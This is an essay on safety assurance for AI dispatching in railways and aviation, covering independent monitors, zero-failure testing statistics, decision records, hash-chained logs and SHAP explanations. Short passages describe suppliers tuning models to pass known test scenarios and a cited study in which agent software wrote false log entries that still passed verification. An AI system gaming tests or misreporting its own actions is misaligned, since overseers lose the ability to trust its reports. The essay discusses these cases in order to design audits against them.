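Two programs can fail together if they share equipment. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) gives the example of an operating system fault that also crashes the safety controller running on it. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) adds that software preparing the inputs a monitor depends on needs the same level of assurance as the monitor. A conflict checker that runs on the dispatching server and reads the same traffic picture has these weaknesses, which a separate interlocking with its own train detection largely avoids.

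A checker can be much less effective when its failures share a cause with those of the dispatching system. Suppose the system produces a dangerous plan once in 1,000 decisions and the checker misses one dangerous plan in 100. If the two fail independently, a dangerous plan gets through once in 100,000 decisions. If every dangerous plan results from a gap in data that both programs use, the checker misses them all, and one gets through every 1,000 decisions. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, therefore requires evidence that safety controls are independent before anyone treats them as independent.

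Independent equipment can also have wrong data, as on the Cambrian line in Wales in 2017, when a signalling system stopped sending temporary speed restrictions to trains. Hobbs and colleagues recommend checking that each component is still sending data and that the values are reasonable. Such checks would catch a train that appears to jump 50 kilometres in a second, but not a missing speed restriction, because the normal speed limit is also a reasonable value.

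During some track work and equipment failures, people also take over checks that the interlocking normally performs. RailSafe, an Australian collection of railway operating procedures, requires staff to cancel automatic route setting in the affected area during signalling failures and track work. The same rule makes sense for AI dispatching, because software should not set routes unaided while part of the safety layer is unavailable.

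### Hazards that the interlocking doesn't cover

An interlocking prevents collisions and derailments on the routes it controls. Some dangerous situations involve neither, as three hypothetical cases show.

Suppose there is a level crossing 300 metres before the junction signal, and F is 600 metres long. If E goes first, F blocks the road for ten minutes while it waits, or fifteen with the speed restriction. The interlocking has worked correctly, since the barriers are down and no train is in danger. But an ambulance may be stuck at the crossing, and impatient pedestrians may climb between the wagons. The optimiser counts only train delay, so it still recommends E first. If E is 200 metres long, it could wait at its own signal without blocking a similar crossing. The railway could solve this with a rule that no train longer than 300 metres may wait at F's signal. The conflict checker would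 then reject the plan unless F could wait somewhere else.

Tunnels pose a harder problem because stopping, normally the safest thing a train can do, may endanger passengers. A red signal protects the train from the one ahead, but if there is smoke or a power failure, people are much harder to evacuate from a tunnel than from open track. Holding trains at every doubt would increase this danger, so a monitor should let a train enter a tunnel only if the way out is likely to stay clear. That requires a forecast, which again depends on the data. The designers of the F-16 system faced a similar problem, and their requirements put "do no harm" ahead of preventing collisions. For example, the system doesn't take over during aerial refuelling, when a sudden climb could itself cause an accident.

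In aviation, a bad plan can weaken the safety layer itself. Suppose the rules allow 40 flights an hour through a sector, the block of airspace that one controller or small team handles. A flow plan with 40 flights obeys the rule even if 25 of them arrive in the first 20 minutes, a rate of 75 an hour. Even though each flight has a legal route and no two are due to collide, the controllers may fall behind and miss a conflict they would normally have noticed. A poor plan doesn't affect how well an interlocking works, but it can affect how well controllers work because it determines their workload. SMART leaves separation to the controllers, so a bad plan from it can weaken safety in the same way.

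A limit of 15 flights in any 20 minutes would catch a plan that schedules more, but it might miss one with 14 flights whose paths cross near a thunderstorm, because the number of flights is only a rough measure of workload. A hazard can become a rule only once somebody has thought of it, so drivers, signallers, controllers and emergency services should help write the rules. Even then, checking plans against the rules can't show whether the rules cover every hazard.

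### The cost of more red signals

The interlocking holds F by keeping a signal red, but F's driver still has to stop. Zhao and colleagues point out that a train can pass a red signal only if it approaches one, so the number of such approaches matters for safety. Stow, Zhao and Harrison studied seven signalling areas and found that about 3.3 percent of signal approaches were to red, with large differences between areas and between individual signals. In *2025: the year of the RABYTS*, the British rail safety body RSSB reports 294 signals passed at danger nationwide in a year and describes the risk as rising.

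If a new dispatching system raised the share of signal approaches made at red from 3.3 to 4 percent, trains would approach about 21 percent more red signals. If drivers kept making mistakes at the same rate, they would also pass about 21 percent more of them. Punctuality might improve, so nobody looking only at delays would notice. The added risk would depend on where these extra approaches occurred, because passing a red signal just before a junction is more dangerous than passing one on an empty line. Automatic braking would prevent many of the consequences.

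A railway can check this premise without examining the model's internals, by comparing how often trains approach the same signals at red before and after it introduces the system. It can also reduce the problem by slowing train F early, so that F reaches the junction at 10:10. F then loses the same ten minutes but doesn't approach a red signal.

People may disable or ignore a monitor that steps in too often. During the development of the F-16 system, one pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch it off. A dispatcher who receives many false conflict warnings may likewise stop reading them.

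### What a faultless year proves

Testing doesn't require anyone to list the hazards in advance, although somebody still has to recognise a failure. Suppose a system fails with an unknown probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* that would make such a faultless run only 5 percent likely:

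(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, if a system completes n trials without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, uses the rule to estimate that claiming damage in less than 1 percent of runs takes a few hundred faultless runs. *R-BED* gives the exact number of failure-free trials as 29 for a bound of 10 percent, 299 for 1 percent and 2,995 for 0.1 percent.

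The busiest area in which DB InfraGO runs ADA-PMB has 2,200 train journeys a day, according to Zieger and Richta. If a dispatching system handled that traffic for a year without a failure, *n* would be 803,000 and the bound would be 3/803,000, or about 4 in a million.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that if the true failure rate were higher than this bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5 percent. This doesn't mean there is a 95 percent probability that the rate is below the bound. To claim that, an analyst must first assume how likely different failure rates are, and when there are few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on that assumption.

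Whether a failure rate of 4 in a million is low enough depends on the consequences of a failure. Over 803,000 journeys a year, a system with that rate would average about three failures, though it could still have a year without any. That average would be excellent if each failure caused an avoidable ten-minute delay, but disastrous if each caused a fatal collision. Commercial aviation requires the most serious failures to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating a rate of one in a billion journeys on this railway would take about 3,700 years without a failure. Testing on this scale can therefore support claims about punctuality, but not the claim that an opaque system could safely replace an interlocking.

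A single failure raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. An operator therefore has to define what counts as a failure before the test begins, or it may be tempted to reclassify an awkward case afterwards.

### Why there are fewer trials than journeys

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but train journeys are not independent. If somebody forgets to enter a speed restriction, the system may make bad decisions about every train that crosses the section that day. If faults typically last a day, it is safer to count days than journeys. A faultless year then has 365 trials, and the bound is 3/365, or 0.8 percent of days, which is about 2,200 times as high as the bound for journeys.

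Counting smaller units doesn't help. ADA-PMB produces recommendations every minute, according to Trackopedia's *Latest news on railway lines, railway infrastructure, track technology*. That makes 525,600 runs a year, but consecutive runs overlap heavily, so a fault in one is likely to reappear in the next.

Rare disruptions leave even less evidence. If a main line closes five times in a year and the system copes each time, the exact formula gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45 percent. The system might fail in almost half of all closures and still have a 5 percent chance of this perfect record. Thousands of days without a closure don't lower this bound, although they make the annual average look better. An operator should therefore report results for disrupted traffic separately.

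The trials must also use traffic similar to what the system will handle later. A new timetable can change which trains meet at a junction, their length and the time between them. Road traffic signals provide some evidence of how much this can matter. *SelectLight* (2026) reports tests of three learned controllers at twice the traffic demand they had trained on. Compared with versions trained at the higher demand, they performed 10, 26 and 67 percent worse on the study's main measure of congestion. The most robust of the three chose between plans generated by a conventional method. This suggests that limiting a model to sensible options can help when conditions change, though road junctions are a loose guide to railways.

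Each software update restarts the count. If a supplier retrains the model every month, each version accumulates only about 66,000 journeys, and the bound rises to 45 in a million. Some of the old evidence may still be relevant if the change is small, and the operator can run the new version on recorded traffic and examine the decisions that differ. But *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) points out that a change to a learned component also changes the failures that the safety subsystem has to tolerate. This qualifies the claim that engineers can verify a monitor once and then leave it alone, because the monitor's logic remains correct but an update may produce a kind of mistake that it was never designed to catch.

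Developers can also tune a system in advance to pass a test without failures, a case considered in *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024). If a supplier has seen the test scenarios, a perfect score may show only that the model fits those scenarios. A regulator can avoid this by keeping some scenarios secret and replacing those after each use.

### Learned dispatchers in unfamiliar disruptions

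Simulators can produce hundreds of closures and breakdowns that would take decades to occur on a real railway. The Magdeburg experiments are among the most realistic, with 29 stations and 343 kilometres of track. Schneider and colleagues blocked a heavily used track in the centre of the network and ran 72 scenarios with between 17 and 41 trains. The dispatching model had trained on various disruptions, but not explicitly on this one. It completed 94 percent of train runs, the same share as without the closure, and moved nearby trains out of the way of the diverted ones.

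The results from the 72 scenarios are good evidence that a learned dispatcher can deal with an unfamiliar closure, but every scenario had the same blocked track, so they are much weaker evidence about other closures. The dispatcher was also compared with a weak alternative, which ran every train at full speed along a random route and completed about 15 percent of runs.

The paper also clarifies that the 94 percent in Digitale Schiene Deutschland's shorter account refers to train runs, not whole scenarios. In a scenario with 30 trains, a 6 percent failure rate means that nearly two trains on average do not reach their destinations. The share of scenarios that needed help may therefore be higher than 6 percent.

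*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable Train Timetable Rescheduling with Graph Representation* (2024) describes a model trained on delays of up to 60 minutes and then tested on delays of up to 180 minutes. On the shorter delays, with 10 trains and 10 stations, the model had produced 62 percent less total delay than a first-come, first-served rule. On the longer delays, it did 27 percent worse than the same rule.

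The table gives the total delay in minutes on the harder problems, averaged over 100 cases. The last column shows the delay a conventional solver achieved with up to about 19 minutes to run.

| Stations × trains | First come, first served | Model trained on short delays | Model retrained on both | Solver with more time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 4,792 | 6,073 | 4,260 | 4,014 |
| 15 × 15 | 10,722 | 10,416 | 7,823 | 6,959 |
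| 20 × 20 | 18,407 | 14,449 | 11,758 | 9,892 |
| 20 × 30 | 24,346 | 12,869 | 12,611 | 9,293 |

The model trained on short delays did much better than the simple rule on the largest problems, so unfamiliar conditions don't always lead to poor decisions. But nobody could have predicted this pattern from its results on short delays, where it beat the rule at every size. Retraining on a mixture of short and long delays removed the weakness on the smallest problems. A regulator should therefore ask which disruptions a model was trained on, as well as how it scored. None of these models could cancel a train or break a connection, which dispatchers sometimes have to do in a serious disruption.

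*Towards Autonomous Railway Operations* tested how a learned dispatcher copes with breakdowns in very dense traffic. The dispatcher trained on scenarios with 10, 20 and 50 trains and then had to manage up to 80. In the 80-train scenarios, no more than 5 percent of trains became deadlocked on average, but only about half reached their destinations. Most of the others never set off in time because the model held them back to avoid congestion. The other methods in the study did worse, and the researchers had deliberately made the traffic harder by running all trains at the same speed in a short period. But a regulator who saw only the deadlock figure would overestimate how well the system coped.

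That study is part of AI4REALNET, a European research project that has also developed a broader set of tests. CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service, lists 12 scenarios and 62 performance indicators, with programs that simulate equipment failures and cyberattacks. Such tests are good for finding faults because they concentrate on difficult conditions. Those conditions are far less common in service, so an operator can't apply the rule of three to the results to estimate how often the system will fail there.

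## What a decision record must contain

A decision record stores the inputs, software version, settings, options, output and human response for a single decision by a dispatching system. An operator needs these records to count how often the system fails, because the count depends on knowing what the system recommended each time and what happened next.

Railways already keep other records that look similar. Developers write debugging logs to find faults in a program. One might show that the solver started at 09:56:02 and ran out of memory at 09:56:40, but the developers choose what the log contains and can change that with any update. Voice recordings preserve what people said, and movement recordings preserve where trains or aircraft went. At the junction, these would show that the dispatcher telephoned the signaller and that E went first, but not that the software predicted E would clear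 the section in 6 minutes. An audit report is somebody's later judgement and can't be more reliable than the records it draws on.

### The junction, field by field

Suppose the system recommends "E first" at 09:56, four minutes before F arrives, and the dispatcher accepts. The record might look like this.

| Field | Entry | Question that nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic snapshot, with the age of each item | Train positions 12 seconds old; list of speed restrictions 1 minute old, none on this section | Did the system know about the speed restriction? |
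| Model and software version | Release 4.2 | Did the fault exist before the last update? |
| Weights and settings | Express minute 1.5, freight minute 1; time limit 60 seconds | Was "E first" right by the railway's own objective? |
| Random seed | 81723 | Would the same software choose the same plan again? |
| Options and scores | E first 10, F first 12 | Did the system consider sending F first? |
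| Screen | "E first, F waits 10 min" | Could the dispatcher have noticed the mistake? |
| Human response | Accepted at 09:56:50 | Did a person decide, and how quickly? |
| Safety layer | Interlocking granted E's route at 10:02; F's signal stayed red until 10:15 | Did the plan work as the system expected? |

The age of each item helps locate a mistake. Here the list of speed restrictions is only a minute old, so probably nobody entered the new restriction. If the list were 16 hours old, somebody might have entered the restriction correctly that morning, and the fault would lie in the connection between two computers. The snapshot should also say "none" explicitly when there are no restrictions, because a blank could mean that the system failed to read the list.

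Weights are easy to overlook because a railway can change them without installing new software. Suppose the railway later lowers the express weight from 1.5 to 1 and doesn't record the old value. An investigator who runs the same version again finds that putting F first carries a penalty of 8 × 1 = 8, while putting E first still carries a penalty of 10, so the software now recommends F. The investigator might conclude that the software malfunctioned that morning, although it had followed its settings.

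The random seed is the number from which a program generates its seemingly random choices. The seed makes no difference with two trains, but in a large area it may affect which of several acceptable plans a solver has found when it runs out of time. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend reporting seeds and exact versions after an incident, and keeping a change log for each new version.

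The list of options can't always be complete. An optimiser discards whole groups of plans without working out each one, so its record should contain the chosen plan, the lower bound and the best plan with the other order, even if finding the last of these takes a second run. A learned model that outputs only a probability has no costs to record, and nobody should invent them afterwards.

The record needs a separate field for what the screen showed, because the dispatcher may see less than the system calculated, or see it later. *Use of Recorded Data* (2026), a working paper from IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, repeats a similar policy that air traffic recordings must be identical to what appeared at the controller's position. At the junction, a dispatcher who sees "F waits 10 min" has little reason to be suspicious, but "E clears in 6 min" might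 have prompted a correction.

A record should show whether a recommendation was accepted, deliberately rejected, or left unused because nobody had time to telephone, as happens with ADA-PMB. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, adds that an approval must refer to the exact action it covers, though even a precise approval doesn't show what the person understood. Suppose the system revises its plan at 09:58 and puts a second express ahead of F. If the record contains only "accepted", the dispatcher may appear to have approved both versions.

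The last field can reveal the missing speed restriction without an accident. Under the plan, E would clear the section by 10:10, but the interlocking held F until 10:15. A program that compares planned and actual times could report the 5-minute difference after just one train.

### What existing recorders leave out

American railways must keep a record of train movements for each dispatching district. FindLaw's *Dispatcher's record of train movements* lists the record's contents as of January 2025, including the dispatchers' hours on duty, the times when trains pass reporting stations, and unusual events. A later rule from the US Department of Transportation modernised the record by deleting a reference to the telegraph and a duty to note the weather every six hours, but it did not add a field for automated advice.

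British operating rules (UK government, 2025) require train times at reporting points and an initial explanation for any single delay of more than 10 minutes. F's actual wait of 15 minutes would need an explanation, though its planned wait of exactly 10 would not. An explanation such as "waiting for an express" would give the cause of the delay but not the reason the express went first.

Recorders on trains have a different purpose. British ones record how the train's controls operate and how the train responds, according to the Rail Delivery Group's *Use of Data Recorders* (2020). American ones capture speed, brake use, throttle position and cab signals, according to the FRA, the federal railway safety regulator. At the junction, E's recorder would show a slow run through the section and F's would show braking for a red signal. Both records would be useful after a collision, but neither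 would contain the recommendation.

Under the FAA's *Section 4. Recorders*, American air traffic control facilities record radio, telephone and data link communications at each position. These include the positions of traffic managers at en route centers and specialists at the national Command Center, so the recordings should capture telephone calls about SMART. But if a specialist reads a recommendation and silently rejects it, the recordings will not show this, although SMART may log it. *Recordings of ATS Operations* mentions traffic predictions only among the data that air traffic services "can also" record.

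Controllers who sit side by side agree on some changes in person, and radio and telephone recordings don't capture these conversations. The UN's International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) therefore recommends recording background sound at their workstations. European rules require it with few exceptions, according to IFATCA.

### Recorders for robots and AI agents

Robotics researchers have designed a recorder whose records include the robot's decisions. Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed it in 2017, and Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) turned the idea into a draft standard in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect what the robot does. Once the memory is full, new entries overwrite the oldest.

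Each entry records the robot's time as well as the recorder's, because the two clocks may differ. Clocks in railway systems may differ too. If a dispatching system's clock ran two minutes fast, it would log a 10:01 recommendation as 10:03, and a signaller who requested the route at 10:02 would seem to have acted before the recommendation existed. A shared identifier for the recommendation, the response and the route request would show which belong together.

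The draft makes most fields optional, including the robot's decision and the reason for it. This makes sense for robots because their equipment varies widely, but a dispatching record would be useless without the decision. Winfield also led the work on IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard that defines levels of transparency for several groups, including accident investigators.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a record for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks such as sending emails or changing databases. Its eight groups of fields include the proposed action, the version of the rules that checked it, the approval prompt that a person saw, and the actual effects. The record omits the model's written reasoning, partly because suppliers may forbid customers to log it and it varies between models. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep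 this reasoning, although they accept that it doesn't always match how the model reached its answer.

Many dispatching systems produce no written reasoning, so any "reason" in their records would come from a separate program. A railway can store these reasons too, but should label them as post hoc explanations because someone may later mistake them for part of the decision.

General standards for AI logs are nearly ready. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes ISO/IEC 24970, now a final draft, as a set of common requirements and an information model for event logs. According to VDE, the German electrotechnical association, the European draft EN 18229-1 covers changes inside a system, such as in sensor values, and outside it, such as in its users. These standards are too broad to cover details such as the weight given to an express train at a junction, so the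 railway still has to specify its own fields.

### Detecting later changes

Someone with access to a decision record could alter it after an accident. The robot standard adds a checksum to each entry, which reveals unintentional corruption, but anyone who changes the entry can also calculate a new checksum. Hash chaining makes it much harder to alter an entry without detection.

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string, the hash, which serves as a fingerprint. Changing one digit of the data gives a completely different hash. In a chain, each hash also covers the one before it:

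*h*ₙ = H(*r*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

Here *r*ₙ is record number *n*, *h*ₙ is its hash and H is the hash function. Suppose somebody changes the express weight in record 501 from 1.5 to 1. This changes *h*₅₀₁, which no longer matches the value used to compute *h*₅₀₂. To hide the change, the person has to recalculate every hash from 501 onwards.

Whoever controls the whole log can rewrite its hash chain in seconds. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) therefore notes that an append-only log doesn't remove the need to trust the operator who runs it. The railway can limit this risk by sending its latest hash to the regulator every hour. A rewritten chain would end in a different hash from the one the regulator holds, so the railway could secretly change only the records made since it last sent a hash.

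Bindschaedler and colleagues publish their hashes on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls, at a cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events. In tests on simulated agent activity, their full system detected every edit, deletion and reordering without a false alarm. They consider the public ledger worthwhile mainly when the parties haven't agreed on a neutral third party. Railways usually have a regulator that can fill that role.

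The hashes also form a tree, which lets an operator prove that one record belongs to the log without revealing the others. With 1,024 records, the proof needs only 10 hashes. A freight company could use this to verify the decision about F without seeing its competitors' data.

### Why an unaltered record can still be false

A hash chain protects whatever the system wrote, including its mistakes. The rail accident inspector Richard Brown reported in *Investigating Software Failures* (2021) that one log on the Cambrian line in 2017 wrongly showed speed restrictions as loaded. A hash chain would have preserved that false entry.

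A log's hash chain can pass verification even when the entries are false. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Hearsay* with a coding agent. They added a hash chain to the agent software's own log and made the software write false entries. In 14 runs the software left out a reply from the AI model, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model had never produced. The chain passed verification all 28 times.

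Careful reading is a poor way to detect altered logs. When researchers made subtle changes to logs, human readers judging by majority vote identified 37 percent of the altered copies and wrongly flagged 10 percent of the clean ones. A separate ledger of the messages between the agent software and the model, stored outside that software's control, worked far better. In a test with rules fixed in advance, comparing the logs with the ledger exposed 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 clean logs.

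Coding agents are very different from dispatching systems, but Zhao proves that incomplete logs are a problem for any software that writes its own logs. A dispatching system could log the same 40 changes to the order of trains on two mornings, each with a dispatcher's approval. On the first morning, those were the only changes. On the second, another change took effect without approval and was never logged. Because the logs are identical, a checker that reads nothing else must reach the same verdict for both mornings, so it can't confirm that a dispatcher approved every change. Disproving that claim is easier, since it takes only one genuine change that is missing from a complete list of approvals.

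Railways have an advantage here because the interlocking is separate from the dispatching system. If the interlocking logs route requests, an auditor can compare its log with the decision record. Each accepted recommendation should lead to a route request, and each change from the planned order should match a recorded decision by the software or a person. This comparison wouldn't reveal recommendations that the dispatcher rejected or never saw. To check those, the railway would need an independent recorder between the dispatching system and the screen.

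Two logs can also match because both copied the same wrong data. The decision record at the junction correctly shows that the system received no speed restriction. An auditor has to check the engineers' own records of the track to discover that a restriction existed.

### Retention and automatic preservation

ICAO requires air traffic services to keep radio and telephone recordings for at least 30 days, and the FAA's default for audio is 45 days. ICAO recommends a minimum of only 24 hours for background sound, so a recording of an accident on Saturday morning may be gone by Monday unless someone saves it. ICAO's *Safety Recommendation* (2022) contains a Dutch proposal to extend this minimum to 30 days. IFATCA questions whether such extensions serve safety or merely allow for slow investigators.

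Automatic preservation could satisfy both sides. The operator would still delete ordinary recordings after 24 hours, but an incident would immediately trigger a protected copy. The trigger should come from outside the dispatching system, for example when a train passes a red signal, because the system may not detect its own mistakes. The copy should cover more than one decision. If engineers imposed the speed restriction at 06:00, the records since then would show how many other trains the system had misjudged. The operator must also preserve the software, because a version number is of little use without it.

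Some problems produce no single event that would draw attention to them. For example, a freight company might need a year of decision records to show that the system repeatedly holds its trains for expresses. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) raises a similar concern, that a six-month legal minimum for keeping AI logs may run out before anyone recognises a problem that builds up slowly.

Storage cost is a weak reason to delete decision records early. If each ADA-PMB snapshot took 5 megabytes, a year of snapshots at one a minute would take 2.6 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Storing the track layout once, instead of in every snapshot, would reduce this further. Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder adds 512 bytes per event, or about 270 megabytes a year at the same rate, and delays each event by about 48 millionths of a second. A railway could keep decision records for years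 even if it deleted voice recordings after a month.

### Suppliers and staff

A contract that gives the railway access to the records should also require an open format, so that the railway can read them without the supplier's software, and a copy on the railway's own storage. If the supplier objects that the records contain trade secrets, encryption can limit what an investigator sees. Bindschaedler and colleagues give each record its own key, so an operator can unlock three records out of a thousand without revealing the rest.

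Staff have stronger grounds for objecting. IFATCA reports that controllers fear managers will use recorded private conversations, including complaints about work, to discipline them. The federation wants background recordings to capture only sound and to be used only for investigating accidents and incidents. It also wants staff and management to agree on who has access, and it wants laws that stop the recordings from being used against controllers in court. The FAA's rules on its existing recorders are looser, allowing them to be used for evaluation, training and quality control.

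Even without background sound, a decision record can show that a particular dispatcher accepted a bad recommendation after two seconds. If managers punish people for this, dispatchers may learn to wait 30 seconds before clicking, or to accept everything because a rejection attracts attention. The recorded response times would then be accurate, but they would be poor evidence of how carefully anyone had checked. Removing names offers only partial protection, because the duty roster shows who was at the desk. A railway could let only safety investigators see individual response times and give managers totals for the whole control room. It would not need to restrict the weights, software versions and options for this reason, because they contain nothing about the dispatcher.

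## Explanations and whether they are true of the model

The decision record at the junction shows that the system received a running time of 6 minutes for E and recommended "E first". It doesn't show how much the running time affected the recommendation, so finding that out requires an explanation.

An explanation is faithful if it correctly states what made the model decide as it did. A faithful explanation can still be wrong about the railway. For example, "E goes first because it will clear the section quickly" correctly states why the model put E first at the junction, but the speed restriction on the track will slow E down. An auditor can test the software to see whether the explanation is faithful, but has to check the engineers' records to see whether it is right about the track.

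### Dividing a decision among its inputs

Feature attribution divides a model's output among its inputs, or features, by giving each one a number for how far it pushed the output up or down. The best-known method, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), uses a formula that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing a group's winnings fairly among its players.

For the junction, let *D* be the cost of sending F first minus the cost of sending E first, so that a positive *D* favours E. If *w* is the weight of an express minute and *r* is E's running time through the section, then

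*D* = 8*w* − (4 + *r*)

The first term is E's weighted wait if F goes first, and the second is F's wait if E goes first. With *w* = 1.5 and *r* = 6, *D* is 12 − 10 = 2.

An attribution also needs a baseline. Suppose the baseline has equal weights and an 11-minute express run. *D* is then 8 − 15 = −7, and F would go first. The method has to divide the rise of 9, from −7 to +2, between the two inputs. Shortening the run raises *D* by 5 and raising the weight adds 4, whichever change is made first, so the shorter run contributes 5 and the weight contributes 4.

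The order usually does matter. Suppose F needs 10 minutes in the baseline instead of 12, so that E would wait only 6 minutes behind it. Raising the weight now adds 3 if it happens before F's running time changes, and 4 if it happens afterwards. Shapley's answer is to average over all possible orders, which gives the weight 3.5. For *M* features, the contribution of feature *j* is

φⱼ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

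The sum covers every set *S* of features that leaves out *j*. The term *v*(*S*) is the model's output when the features in *S* have their actual values and the others have baseline values. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in *S* come before *j*. The contributions add up to the difference between the model's actual output and its baseline output.

This calculation quickly becomes too long to do in full. *Enhancing Runway Configuration Assistant Model*, by Ebensperger, Razzaghi and colleagues, explains a learned NASA program that recommends which runways an airport should use. The program has 32 features, which can form about 4.3 billion sets. The researchers used Kernel SHAP, which samples some of these sets, fills in the missing features with values from past data, and runs the model on each mixture. It then fits a weighted linear equation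 to the results, and the coefficients are the estimated contributions. Because the sampling is random, two runs can give slightly different explanations, so an operator that stores explanations should also store their random seeds.

Shapley values can be computed quickly when a model has few features. In one example, the software package *shapr* (2025) took 9.8 seconds to explain about 146 predictions of bicycle rentals from seven features.

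The attribution at the junction is exact and faithful, but it would be the same whether E really needed 6 minutes or 11, because the method uses the value the system received. A dispatcher who reads "short running time +5, express priority +4" might well think it confirms the recommendation. Displaying the 6-minute running time, which needs no Shapley formula, would be more likely to expose the error.

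### Baselines and correlated inputs

A supplier can change an attribution completely by changing the baseline, so an attribution means almost nothing unless the baseline is given with it. If the railway compared this decision with an ordinary morning, when the weight is 1.5 and E needs 6 minutes, *D* would be 2 in both cases and both inputs would contribute zero. That attribution would also be faithful, since nothing about the decision is unusual. But a dispatcher could easily conclude from it that running time doesn't matter, although two more minutes would eliminate E's advantage.

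Correlated inputs cause a subtler problem. Suppose company A's trains always take 6 minutes through a section, company B's always take 12, and each runs half the trains. A model receives both the company and the running time but outputs only the running time, which averages 9 minutes. For one of A's trains the output is 6, so an attribution has to account for a difference of −3 minutes from the average.

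Kernel SHAP, as NASA used it, replaces each missing input without regard to the others, and gives running time −3 and the company 0. A conditional method, such as the one in *shapr*, fills in values that normally occur with the known ones. Knowing that the train belongs to A is then enough to predict 6 minutes, so running time and the company get −1.5 each, although the model never uses the company.

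*A Decision Support System for Safer Airplane Landings* (2021), which applied SHAP to predictions of runway conditions, describes its explanations as "true to the model instead of true to the data". That seems the right choice for an auditor who wants to know what a model did. But a regulator looking for discrimination should look beyond the zero attributed to the company, because B's trains may still lose every contest for being slow. The conditional method gives some indication of this.

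Replacing inputs separately also creates impossible trains, such as one of B's that takes 6 minutes. The training data contains no such trains, so the model's output for them may be erratic, and the explanation depends on that output. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues warn that SHAP is likely to misrepresent a model's decision process when features are correlated. On a railway, nearly all features are correlated, including speed, length, train type and operator.

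### SHAP on runways and at Derby

The NASA study shows how hard it is to confirm that an attribution is right. At Charlotte and Dallas/Fort Worth, wind had the most influence on the recommended runways, followed by cloud ceiling and visibility, much as the researchers expected. At Denver, the hour of the day also mattered. The researchers then used an older way of ranking features, shuffling the values of each feature in turn and measuring how much the model's accuracy fell. The two methods gave similar results, so they concluded that the SHAP values were accurate.

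This conclusion is too strong. Both methods mix values from different situations, so both can go wrong in the same way when features are correlated. They also disagreed at Denver, where wind ranked first under SHAP and the hour ranked first under shuffling. This may be partly because the researchers averaged the SHAP values within each group of related features when they should have added them. Averaging divides the combined influence of the six hourly features by six, but that of the two wind components by only two.

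Accuracy was about 82 percent at Charlotte, 80 percent at Dallas/Fort Worth and 53 percent at Denver. SHAP produces equally neat charts for all three airports because it explains recommendations whether they are right or wrong.

The closest railway counterpart is *Explaining Decision-Making in Railway Route Decision Using SHAP And Machine Learning* (2025), from the University of Birmingham. It combines SHAP with XGBoost, a program that builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The researchers trained XGBoost on historical railway data to predict the best routes for trains, and used SHAP to calculate how much inputs such as track changes and train status contributed to each decision. The abstract reports that preliminary testing around Derby showed "improved explainability and decision reliability". It gives no sample size, accuracy figure or measure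 of either improvement, and the full paper was still unpublished in late April 2026.

The abstract also mentions no test of whether the SHAP values matched what drove the model, and no trial with signallers. The study therefore shows that SHAP can be applied to a railway route model, but not whether a signaller should believe the explanations.

Historical data can also lack the real reason for a decision. *Modeling train route decisions during track works* tested models that predict how planners route trains around construction sites. The best model was right in 60.8 percent of cases for 2021 and 58.6 percent for 2022, and the sites differed in important ways that the data didn't capture. SHAP would still divide each prediction among the recorded inputs, so its explanation wouldn't reveal that a cause was missing. Such gaps may be common because of how dispatchers work. Those at the control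 centre in Malmö reschedule trains with a pen and a printed graph, according to the Swedish *MATRIX final report*.

### What would have reversed the decision

In one of NASA's examples from Charlotte, wind and cloud ceiling count against "the given configuration", but the researchers write that it is unclear which configuration this is. A controller can't judge reasons for or against an unnamed runway configuration. A contrastive explanation avoids this problem by comparing the chosen option with a named alternative. At the junction, it would compare the weighted waits, which are 12 if F goes first and 10 if E goes first.

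A counterfactual explanation gives a change in the inputs that would have reversed the decision. With the weight at 1.5, *D* = 12 − (4 + *r*) = 8 − *r*, which is negative when *r* is above 8. The explanation is therefore "F would go first if E needed more than 8 minutes". A dispatcher who knows about the speed restriction, and that E will need 11 minutes, can see that the recommendation is wrong. The explanation is useful even though the system's data are wrong, because it identifies the fact the dispatcher should check.

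Unfortunately, the same decision has several counterfactuals. Each row below changes one input and leaves the others alone.

| Input | Value the system used | F would go first if it were |
|---|---|---|
| E's time in the section | 6 minutes | more than 8 minutes |
| E's arrival | 10:04:00 | later than 10:04:48 |
| F's time in the section | 12 minutes | less than 10 minutes 40 seconds |
| Weight of an express minute | 1.5 | less than 1.25 |

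A program that looks for the smallest change in minutes would choose E's arrival, because a 48-second delay is enough. That explanation is just as true, but it gives the dispatcher no reason to think about the speed restriction. Designers should prefer inputs that dispatchers may know better than the software, such as running times and closed tracks. Changes can also combine. If E arrived 30 seconds late and needed 7 minutes, F should go first, although neither change would be enough alone.

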